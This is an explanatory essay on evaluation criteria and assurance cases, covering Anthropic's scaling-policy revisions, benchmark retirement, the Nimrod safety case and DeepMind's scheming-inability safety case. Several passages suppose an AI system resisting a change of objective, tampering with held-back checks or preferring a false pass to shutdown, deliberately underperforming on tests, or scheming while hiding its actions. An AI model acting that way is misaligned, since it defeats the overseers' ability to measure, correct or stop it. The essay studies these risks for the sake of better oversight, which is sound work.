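| 2.0 (October 2024) | A general argument that a model is far from each threshold replaces tests fixed in advance | Fixed tests may miss new risks or be too cautious |
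| 2.0 (October 2024) | The ability to survive and copy itself leads to more testing instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards | The original level did not justify those safeguards |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Anthropic no longer promises to define the next level's tests before it builds models at the current level | Thresholds do not fall into neat levels |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | The security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and the main risks don't depend on theft |
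| 3.0 (February 2026) | Many safeguards become recommendations for the whole industry | One company cannot control the total risk |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | "Double the rate of progress" refers to AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity | The old wording was ambiguous |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | A steady or slowing pace of progress does not meet the research threshold, even if AI contributes a great deal | The threshold should capture the start of rapid self-improvement |

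Before version 2.0, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, according to its record of updates (Anthropic, 2026). It then extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, saying that the shorter one had led to rushed work. Because the deadline was a number, outsiders could see that Anthropic had missed it, even though the three-day delay probably made no difference to anyone's safety. It is much harder to show that a company has failed to argue that a model is "sufficiently far" from a threshold.

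Version 2.2 took effect in the same month that Anthropic first applied its stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3. The company's stated reason for leaving out insiders may be sound, but outsiders have most reason to ask for evidence when a company narrows a standard at about the time it has to start meeting it.

### The 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly commits the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that "keep risks below acceptable levels". Version 3.0 dropped that commitment and changed the threshold for automated AI research. The lowest threshold had been a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic had promised that, if a model reached this threshold, it would make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing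 goals of its own. The new threshold was a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, which is close to the old policy's next threshold up.

Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the old threshold, but that it was getting harder to rule out a crossing with confidence. So the rewrite moved the nearest threshold further away just as the models were approaching it. In the meantime, Anthropic had promised, and begun to publish, reports on the risk of sabotage by its most capable models. These reports replaced some of what the old threshold would have required.

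Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its preset capability levels had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, for instance, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those results were not good evidence that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic also said that governments had acted slowly and that no company could provide the strongest forms of security alone. It argued that the world might become less safe if it stopped while less careful companies continued.

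Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research organisation, assess these arguments in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. They are most concerned about the loss of the pause commitment, because publicly breaking it would have embarrassed Anthropic, whereas a report that admits to high risk will attract less attention. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own policies. However, the old commitment had an exception that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones, and Williams and Freund had already doubted that the company would pause. They conclude that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments nobody will follow.

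Williams and Freund also report Anthropic's argument that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Any decision rule has this problem if an unwelcome result harms the evaluator. Weakening the consequence reduces the incentive, but it also makes the threshold less useful. Another solution is to let someone else decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Version 3.0 of the policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances, so Williams and Freund say Anthropic will mostly be assessing itself.

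### A factor of 1.97

Under version 3.4, Anthropic's models meet the research threshold if they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. They also meet it if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the baseline rate, plausibly because of automation, and expects the trend to lead to even faster progress. The baseline is the higher of the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help.

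Suppose AI capabilities used to improve by 10 units a year, but would now improve by only 5 without AI's help because new ideas have become harder to find. If AI help brings the rate back to 10, AI has doubled the pace, but under the July change the threshold isn't met because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue instead of accelerating. This makes sense if the threshold is meant to detect runaway progress, but it means a company could depend on AI for half of its progress without crossing the threshold.

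The change took effect on 8 July 2026, one week before Anthropic assessed its models for its next report. SiliconANGLE reported in August that Anthropic thought the threshold had not been met, but was less confident of this than before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

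According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated from the private version of Anthropic's report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2. If the baseline were a ninefold improvement in one year, a factor of 2 would mean an 81-fold improvement and a factor of 1.97 about 76-fold. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell these apart. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold in July.

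In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argued in November that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra relied on METR's finding that progress between October 2025 and October 2026 was about twice as fast as in the previous twelve months. But the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate without much help from AI, which is not necessarily the rate in the previous year. As in Utah, the conclusion depends heavily on the baseline. Outsiders could not settle the matter because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers move faster.

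On 10 November Anthropic stated in a financial filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Zinner points out that much of the evidence about past progress arrives late, so a company that waits for it may act too late. The word "expect" in the policy therefore makes the threshold safer, but it also makes the decision harder to check because the decision depends on forecasts that Anthropic has not published.

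The policy gives less detail about what should happen next. Anthropic plans to record and analyse all critical AI development work and to carry out ambitious security research. It also promises an outside review if a report on such capable models has important redactions. It has to delay development or release only when it is clearly ahead of everyone else, or when all the leading competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match.

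On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A company can therefore pause without having promised to. But outsiders could not have predicted from the policy that this result would lead to a pause, and the policy doesn't say what should end one. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legislation that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". A legal limit would take some of these decisions away from the companies, though legislators would still have to define the baseline.

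### Corrections and moved goalposts

Any long-lived criterion will need changes, and several of Anthropic's changes were improvements. Version 3.1, for example, removed an ambiguity that could have led two honest people to opposite conclusions. But a company that changes its criteria to suit itself will also describe the changes as improvements.

The best protection is to make the change before seeing the results. Suppose the company with the complaints agent discovers, halfway through the trial, that a software fault lost a week of delivery records. If the people who decide to leave out that week don't know how either group performed, they can't be doing so to get the result they prefer. They should leave it out for both groups. If they already know that the agent did badly that week, the same decision is suspect even though the fault was real.

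AI developers can rarely stay ignorant in this way, because they use their own models every day. In July 2026 Anthropic's staff must have had some idea of how fast their research was going. That doesn't mean they changed the threshold to avoid crossing it, and in November Anthropic declared that it had crossed the revised one. A simple precaution would be to apply a stricter threshold immediately, but a looser one only to models whose training begins after the change.

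Recording the reason for a change also helps, if someone could disagree with it. "To better reflect our intent" could justify any change, but critics can examine the claim that "a steady pace of progress could continue without accelerating". Anthropic (2026) publishes marked-up comparisons of successive versions of its policy, showing which words changed, and its *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report. Disclosing changes in these ways is much better than switching outcomes without declaring it, as has happened in medical trials.

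If a criterion changes after the results are in, the evaluator can report the results under both the old and new versions. If the complaints agent leads by 4 points under the old definition of "solved" and by 6 under the new one, readers can see that the decision depends on the change. If it leads by 7 and 8 points, the decision is the same under both definitions. For a safety threshold, the evaluator can report whether the models would have crossed the previous version.

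Similarly, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording and target date of published safety goals that the company has completed or significantly changed. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its own safeguards at least as well as all participants in its public bounty programme combined. The target date was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic declared the goal complete in October. Readers can compare this result with the original goal, but they still have to rely on Anthropic's judgement of which set of findings was "more substantial in aggregate".

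The evaluator can also list in advance the events that will lead to a revision. The company might promise to review its 5-point threshold if the law on refunds changes, or if the human team's share of solved complaints moves by more than 10 points. A narrow failure by the agent should not be on the list. If the company revises the threshold for a reason nobody foresaw, it helps to ask whether it would have made the same change if the result had gone the other way. An outsider can usually answer that more honestly.

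### Retiring a benchmark

Sometimes the measure itself stops being useful. In 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark that METR had checked against maintainers' decisions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* attributes the decision to faults in the benchmark's design and to contamination, meaning that models had seen the problems or their solutions in training. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place.

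The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent within eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. A review led by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 of them broken, while experienced software engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark is faulty and no longer recommends it. The true share could be higher, because nobody reviewed the tasks the filter didn't flag.

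Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, so they rejected correct programs. Others checked too little and accepted incomplete ones. If models had failed every broken task, none could have scored much above 70 percent, so a model that scored 80.3 percent must have passed some. The errors therefore both raise and lower scores, and a developer can't correct an old score by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

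OpenAI uses benchmark scores in decisions about safety and release, so retiring a benchmark can break a rule that depends on it. Suppose a developer has promised a full safety review for any model that passes 75 percent of a benchmark's tasks. If it drops the benchmark, the promise no longer has any effect. The developer should first run several models on both the old benchmark and its replacement, then choose a new threshold that would trigger a review for the same models. It could also decide beforehand when to audit a benchmark, for example as soon as any model passes 60 percent of the tasks. A company that audits only when it dislikes its score will still find real faults, but it will tend to find them in the tests where it did badly.

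### Updating the proxy during optimisation

A success criterion should stay fixed while the evaluator collects results, but developers can change the proxy that a system optimises in training as often as they like. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that fully optimising a proxy drives the features it omits to their minimum, and they also show that people can get better results by updating the proxy as the system works.

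Neth's two-feature world, where 2^x + 2^y can be at most 20 and true value is x + y, shows why. Suppose the system starts at (3, 3) and maximises x. It first uses up the spare resources and reaches (3.58, 3), with a true value of 6.58. If people then tell it to maximise y, it gives up some x to raise y. If they switch back when it reaches (3, 3.58), and keep switching at those two points, true value stays between 6.58 and the maximum of 6.64. Neither proxy works well alone, but people switch before either does much damage.

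If people check only after the system has finished, it will reach (4.25, 0) before they switch. It will then pass through the best state on its way to (0, 4.25), which is just as bad. So the method depends on how quickly people notice a problem compared with how quickly the system works.

Switching the system to y, like holding y fixed, requires people to know about y and be able to measure it. The loss of y also has to be reversible, which it may not be if y is a customer's trust or an endangered species. Finally, the system has to accept the new proxy. A system maximising x would get less x if people switched it to y, so one capable enough to understand this has a reason to prevent the switch.

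### Stopping when held-back checks fail

A more cautious approach is to stop the system when its proxy and other signs of success begin to diverge. Machine-learning researchers already do this with a validation set, which is data they hold back from training. Designers can do the same if they have more measures of the goal than the system needs to optimise, and hold the extra ones back.

For the complaints agent, the company could train on the reviewers' verdicts and the accuracy of payments. It would keep two other measures out of training: how many customers write again about the same problem within two months, and how many can correctly explain, when phoned, what the company owed them. Training would stop if the training score rose for two rounds in a row while either held-back measure got clearly worse, because the agent might have found a way to satisfy the reviewers without helping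 the customers.

The held-back checks should cover only what the company wants, not its guesses about how the agent will work, such as how many messages it will send. Good and bad unexpected solutions can look equally strange, and only a check on the real goal can distinguish them.

A capable system might also know about the checks and try to influence them. Designers could respond by giving it the goal of pursuing the task if the checks pass and shutting down if they fail. This is meant to give the system a reason to keep the checks accurate, just as patients who care about their health have a reason not to tamper with a blood test that guides their treatment. But a system that cares only about completing its task might prefer a false pass to a shutdown, so this idea works only if designers can make the condition part of the system's actual goal.

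A more ordinary problem is that people will want to restart the agent after a halt. If the company adjusts the agent each time until both held-back measures look good, the company is also optimising against those measures, though more slowly. It should record every halt and the changes that followed, and replace the held-back measures after two or three restarts.

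## Assurance cases and the review of decisions

By the end of its trial, the company has a measured lead for its complaints agent, the second team's checks on the reviewers and a record of every halt in training. A manager must still decide whether this evidence justifies adopting the agent. In defence, nuclear power and rail, engineers set out the reasoning behind such decisions in an *assurance case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a stated claim about a system is true in a stated setting. When the claim is about safety, they call the argument a safety case.

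An assurance case starts from a top claim. Its authors divide this into sub-claims, support each with evidence, and list the assumptions the argument depends on. They also look for *defeaters*, specific reasons a claim, or the step from evidence to a claim, might be wrong.

The top claim should describe the intended outcome. If the company claimed only that the agent had passed its test, it could prove the claim without learning whether customers got what they were owed. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) wrote *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* for the US Department of Defense. They use the same top claim for every AI system, that within its defined scope it will "achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks".

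The scope matters because a system that works in one setting may fail in another. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, from Britain's Military Aviation Authority, defines a safety case as an argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Military aircraft fly in settings that vary a lot from task to task, while airlines fly in a stable and well-understood one. Similarly, an agent that handles complaints about shoes well could do badly with complaints about medicines.

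### A short case for the complaints agent

The company's case could look like this:

| Part | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Over the next year, the agent will solve a larger share of order complaints than the human team would, without paying out much more in error | The claims below |
| Sub-claim | In the trial, reviewers marked more of the agent's complaints as solved, by too much for chance to explain | A measured lead of 6 points on randomly assigned cases |
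| Sub-claim | Reviewers judged both groups equally accurately | The second team's investigations |
| Sub-claim | The agent did not pay out much more in error | Payment records for the same cases |
| Sub-claim | Next year's complaints, refund terms and agent will be much like those in the trial | Sales forecasts, and a rule that any change to the agent requires a new test |
| Assumption | Nothing else could undo the result | The failures that staff imagined in their pre-mortem |

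Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, propose a stricter way of building such cases, in which each step should be deductive, meaning that if all the sub-claims are true, the claim above them must be true as well. The company's case therefore needs its final assumption, because without it every sub-claim could be true and the top claim could still be false, for example if the human team gets much better software next year. If nobody can support such an assumption, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest leaving it in the case without evidence, as a reminder that something is missing.

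An *undercutting* defeater weakens the link between the evidence and a claim. If the company trained the agent on the same reviewers' earlier verdicts, the agent may have learned to write messages that persuade them, in which case a high score no longer shows that customers got their money. If the second team overturns about the same share of "solved" verdicts in both groups, the company can dismiss this doubt.

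A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that a claim is false. Suppose 12 percent of the agent's customers write again about the same problem within two months, compared with 7 percent of the human team's. The company reads their messages and finds that most of the agent's customers who wrote again had bought from outside sellers, whose refund terms the agent can't see. The company can fix the agent and repeat the trial, or limit the top claim to its own sales. If it limits the claim, it should check the narrower claim on new complaints, because it chose the limit after seeing the results.

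Bloomfield and Rushby consider an assurance case good enough when no remaining credible doubt would change the conclusion. Some doubts can stay, provided somebody has examined and consciously accepted them.

Precise wording also helps. Bloomfield and Rushby change the reported claim that a system "passed N tests" to N successes in a row with no other failures, because almost any system will eventually pass N tests if nobody counts the failures. The same correction would reveal that a developer had picked a leaderboard score from 27 private attempts.

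A long argument can be weak even if every part looks strong. If a case depends on 20 independent sub-claims, each with a 95 percent chance of being true, the chance that they are all true is 36 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby accept multiplying probabilities in this way but mostly prefer rough grades such as "high" and "medium". They cite an examination of 12 methods for calculating confidence in assurance cases, which showed that every method could give implausible answers.

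### What a passed test is worth

The most important rule in Assurance 2.0 for a system under optimisation pressure is that evidence must distinguish a claim from its negation. A test must be one that a good agent would probably pass and a bad agent would probably fail.

Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a program that determines whether a system's test results are correct. Engineers have checked this program thoroughly against the previous version of the system. If the requirements have changed since then, that check is no evidence that the program can judge results against the new requirements, because the check would have gone equally well either way.

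Let p be the chance of seeing some evidence if a claim is true, and q the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. One measure of the evidence's weight is

(p − q) / (p + q),

which is 1 when only a true claim could produce the evidence and 0 when the evidence is equally likely either way. Dividing p by q gives the factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds that the claim is true.

Suppose half of all candidate agents are good, and good agents pass a test 95 percent of the time:

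| Share of bad agents that pass | Weight of a pass | Chance that an agent is good if it passes | Chance that it is good if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 90% | 5% |
| 50% | 0.31 | 66% | 9% |
| 90% | 0.03 | 51% | 33% |

If developers optimise bad agents until 90 percent of them pass a test, a pass is almost no evidence that an agent is good, even though the test hasn't changed and good agents do as well on it as before. More tests of the same kind add little. An agent would have to pass 41 independent tests in a row before the chance that it was good reached 90 percent, and a good agent would do that only 12 percent of the time.

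The company could easily miss this if it looked only at its final confidence. If it was 90 percent sure of the agent before the weakened test, it would still be about 90 percent sure after a pass, but nearly all of that confidence would come from what it already believed. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore assess the weight of evidence separately from confidence in the claim.

If reviewers judge both groups equally well, an agent no better than the human team has a 1 in 400 chance of getting a measured lead of 5 points. If polished messages mislead reviewers as much as in the earlier example, that chance rises to about 1 in 2. The undercutting defeater could therefore turn very strong evidence into weak evidence, so the company should resolve it before relying on the lead.

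### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case can become a proxy too. On 2 September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed and reached a very hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, investigated the wider causes in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

Regulations had required a safety case for military aircraft since 2002. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team drew up the Nimrod's, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes Haddon-Cave as saying that this took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. He found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. The work became "essentially a paperwork and 'tickbox' exercise".

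BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified". The hazard behind the fire was among them, but BAE Systems gave its customer the impression that it had finished the job. The ministry's team later rated that hazard "tolerable", and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading the reports. According to the Military Aviation Authority, only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site, gave full access to the safety case. The authority also criticises a failure to learn from earlier incidents in which fuel escaped during refuelling.

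The ministry wanted safe aircraft, but a team could satisfy the regulations by producing a signed safety case. The people who produced this one assumed the aircraft was safe, so they would probably have signed it whether or not the aircraft was safe. Under the rule in Assurance 2.0, their signatures had almost no weight as evidence.

The problem went beyond one aircraft. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes consultants who wrote enormous documents to justify their invoices, often without seeing the aircraft. The consultants argued that the aircraft was safe instead of asking why it might not be, and auditors checked the process more than the content.

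Existing records can give false reassurance in AI governance as well. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) contains 64 cases in which an investigator needs to know, for example, who authorised an AI agent's action. Methods that checked only for the presence of certain kinds of record wrongly treated the records as sufficient in 50 to 75 percent of cases. The cases were artificial, so those percentages don't show how common the mistake is in practice.

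Haddon-Cave recommended that the armed forces write their own safety cases, keep them short and give maintenance staff and aircrew a major role. He also recommended calling them "risk cases", as a reminder that their purpose is to manage risk, not to assume safety. The speech nevertheless describes safety cases as invaluable when used properly, and the review concludes that a careful one would have prevented the loss of XV230.

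These remedies had mixed success. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, gives its inspectors a summary of the review's criticisms. But *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the Ministry of Defence reviewed risk cases and rejected them. The Military Aviation Authority still found that safety cases often collected evidence without an argument connecting it. It revised its rules after commissioning a study that reported in 2016.

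Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a more demanding remedy than a new name: asking a separate team to write a *countercase*, which argues that the top claim is false. That team needs only one strong defeater to succeed, so it has good reason to look closely at any hazard left open.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

AI developers have begun to write safety cases for their most capable models, often to argue that a model lacks some dangerous ability. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend). DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need to hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans can and understand its own situation well enough. Its tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do both.

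Six outside reviewers spent about four working months in total examining this argument with Assurance 2.0. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) praises it as unusually explicit but identifies large gaps in the top claim. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers supplied their own definition, which included any single incident costing more than $1 billion. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide whether to release the model.

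The reviewers questioned whether severe harm requires great stealth, citing two accidents in which nobody was hiding anything. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

The CrowdStrike failure shows that one change can cause severe harm before anyone stops it. Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, however, and neither accident proves that a saboteur could cause similar harm on purpose. DeepMind had supported its claim about stealth mainly by saying that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled human employees from sabotaging the company, which is too little evidence for such an important step in the argument.

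Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases for frontier AI concentrate too much on tests just before release. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers make careful decisions throughout their design, and tests are only one check on those decisions. An AI safety case should similarly cover choices made in training and monitoring after release. Reviewers also need to know how a developer trained a model before they can judge whether a bad model would have passed the tests 10 or 90 percent of the time, and therefore how much weight to give a pass. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that outside auditors examine companies' raw test results as well as their safety cases.

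Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want regulators to make developers publish the assumptions behind their tests and justify them to outside experts. When a developer concludes from tests that an existing model is not dangerous, it assumes that:

- its evaluators have thought of every important way the model could cause harm;
- a model that fails the test tasks could not do the dangerous task either;
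- the evaluators have got the model to perform as well as it can.

A model that deliberately does badly violates the last assumption. The table of pass rates applies here too, if a "pass" means that the model shows no dangerous ability. If 90 percent of models with dangerous abilities can hide them, a pass is very weak evidence that a model lacks them.

Barnett and Thiergart list seven further assumptions for predicting what future models will be able to do. One is that warning signs will appear early enough for developers to notice them before a dangerous ability arrives. If each assumption had an independent 90 percent chance of being true, the chance of all seven being true would be 48 percent. Barnett and Thiergart think developers cannot currently justify many of their assumptions, especially about models that might cause harm on their own initiative. They want regulators to halt development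 when the justifications are inadequate.

Publishing assumptions takes little effort and gives critics specific claims to challenge, so that part of the proposal is easy to support. The halt is much more contentious. It would make the assumptions binding, but it would also give a developer a strong reason to write confident justifications for weak ones. The proposal therefore depends on expert reviewers who have nothing to lose by rejecting those justifications.

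### Reviews at each stage of a project

If people write an assurance case only at the end of a project, any serious problem they find will be expensive to fix. The Military Aviation Authority's manual summarises a warning from the safety engineer Tim Kelly about "apologetic" safety cases. To avoid a redesign, the people writing these cases assemble whatever evidence they have and explain why the faults don't matter.

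Public bodies can reduce this risk by approving projects in stages. Britain's Ministry of Defence introduced a process with three approvals, based on a strategic outline case, an outline business case and a full business case. The Military Aviation Authority also accepted a recommendation to give its endorsement at important points in an aircraft programme and before registering an aircraft. Kapusta and colleagues include approval gates in their framework for AI systems and require further checks after deployment, because a system or its surroundings may change.

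The company could review its agent at three points:

| Decision | What the company needs to know |
|---|---|
| Start a pilot | The definition of "solved" describes what customers should get, and staff have tried to find ways around it |
| Start the trial | The agent made no serious errors in the pilot, and reviewers apply the definition consistently |
| Adopt the agent | The full assurance case holds, and someone has answered every serious defeater |

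At each review, the company should write down what evidence it will require at the next one. Otherwise it can lower the standard each time to fit what the project has achieved.

Extra reviews add little if they all depend on the same information. Suppose a bad project has a 50 percent chance of passing any one review. If three reviews are independent, it has a 12.5 percent chance of passing all of them. But if all three panels rely on the project team's report, a report that misleads one panel will probably mislead the others, and the project's chance of passing all three could stay close to 50 percent. Three organisations worked on the Nimrod safety case, but the ministry's team did not read BAE Systems' reports carefully and QinetiQ did not read them at all.

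### Evidence that assurance cases work

In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins conclude that the empirical evidence for the value of safety cases is weak. They work at the University of York, where researchers developed much of the method, so they have little reason to understate its benefits. The main review they found relied on published literature and interviews with people who use assurance cases. They regard reports of large projects that succeeded with safety cases as little more than detailed anecdotes. Some critics think industries would do more good by spending the money that goes to safety cases on writing and following detailed technical standards.

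*Ethical Assurance* (2021) also calls the evidence inconclusive, partly because practice varies so much between industries and partly because researchers struggle to get enough data to measure an effect. Serious accidents are rare. If a type of system had one accident per 1,000 years of operation and safety cases halved that rate, a study would need about 47,000 years of operation in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

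The well-documented loss of the Nimrod can be used to argue both for and against safety cases, because a careful one might have saved the aircraft, but the careless one it had gave people false confidence. One accident also can't show how many others safety cases have prevented.

The review of DeepMind's safety case is encouraging for Assurance 2.0 because the reviewers found gaps that matter, but it covers a single case, and the reviewers were assessing their own work. Two of them also tried weighing the evidence formally. This made them look at the evidence from different angles, but they found the results "not directly useful".

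Habli and colleagues suggest comparing safety cases with rival methods on real projects. For aircraft software, researchers could count safety incidents over five years in projects that use a structured safety case, a detailed hazard log or the usual certification documents. They might plausibly find that a more rigorous argument makes little difference for conventional wheel brakes but prevents incidents in software that steers an unmanned aircraft on the ground. If so, assurance cases may be more useful for AI agents than they have been for familiar machines.

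A quicker experiment would test the review itself. Researchers could plant known faults in copies of an assurance case and give several teams the same number of hours to find them, with only half the teams using Assurance 2.0. Within a few weeks, this could show whether reviewers who use the method find more faults, though not whether the method prevents accidents.
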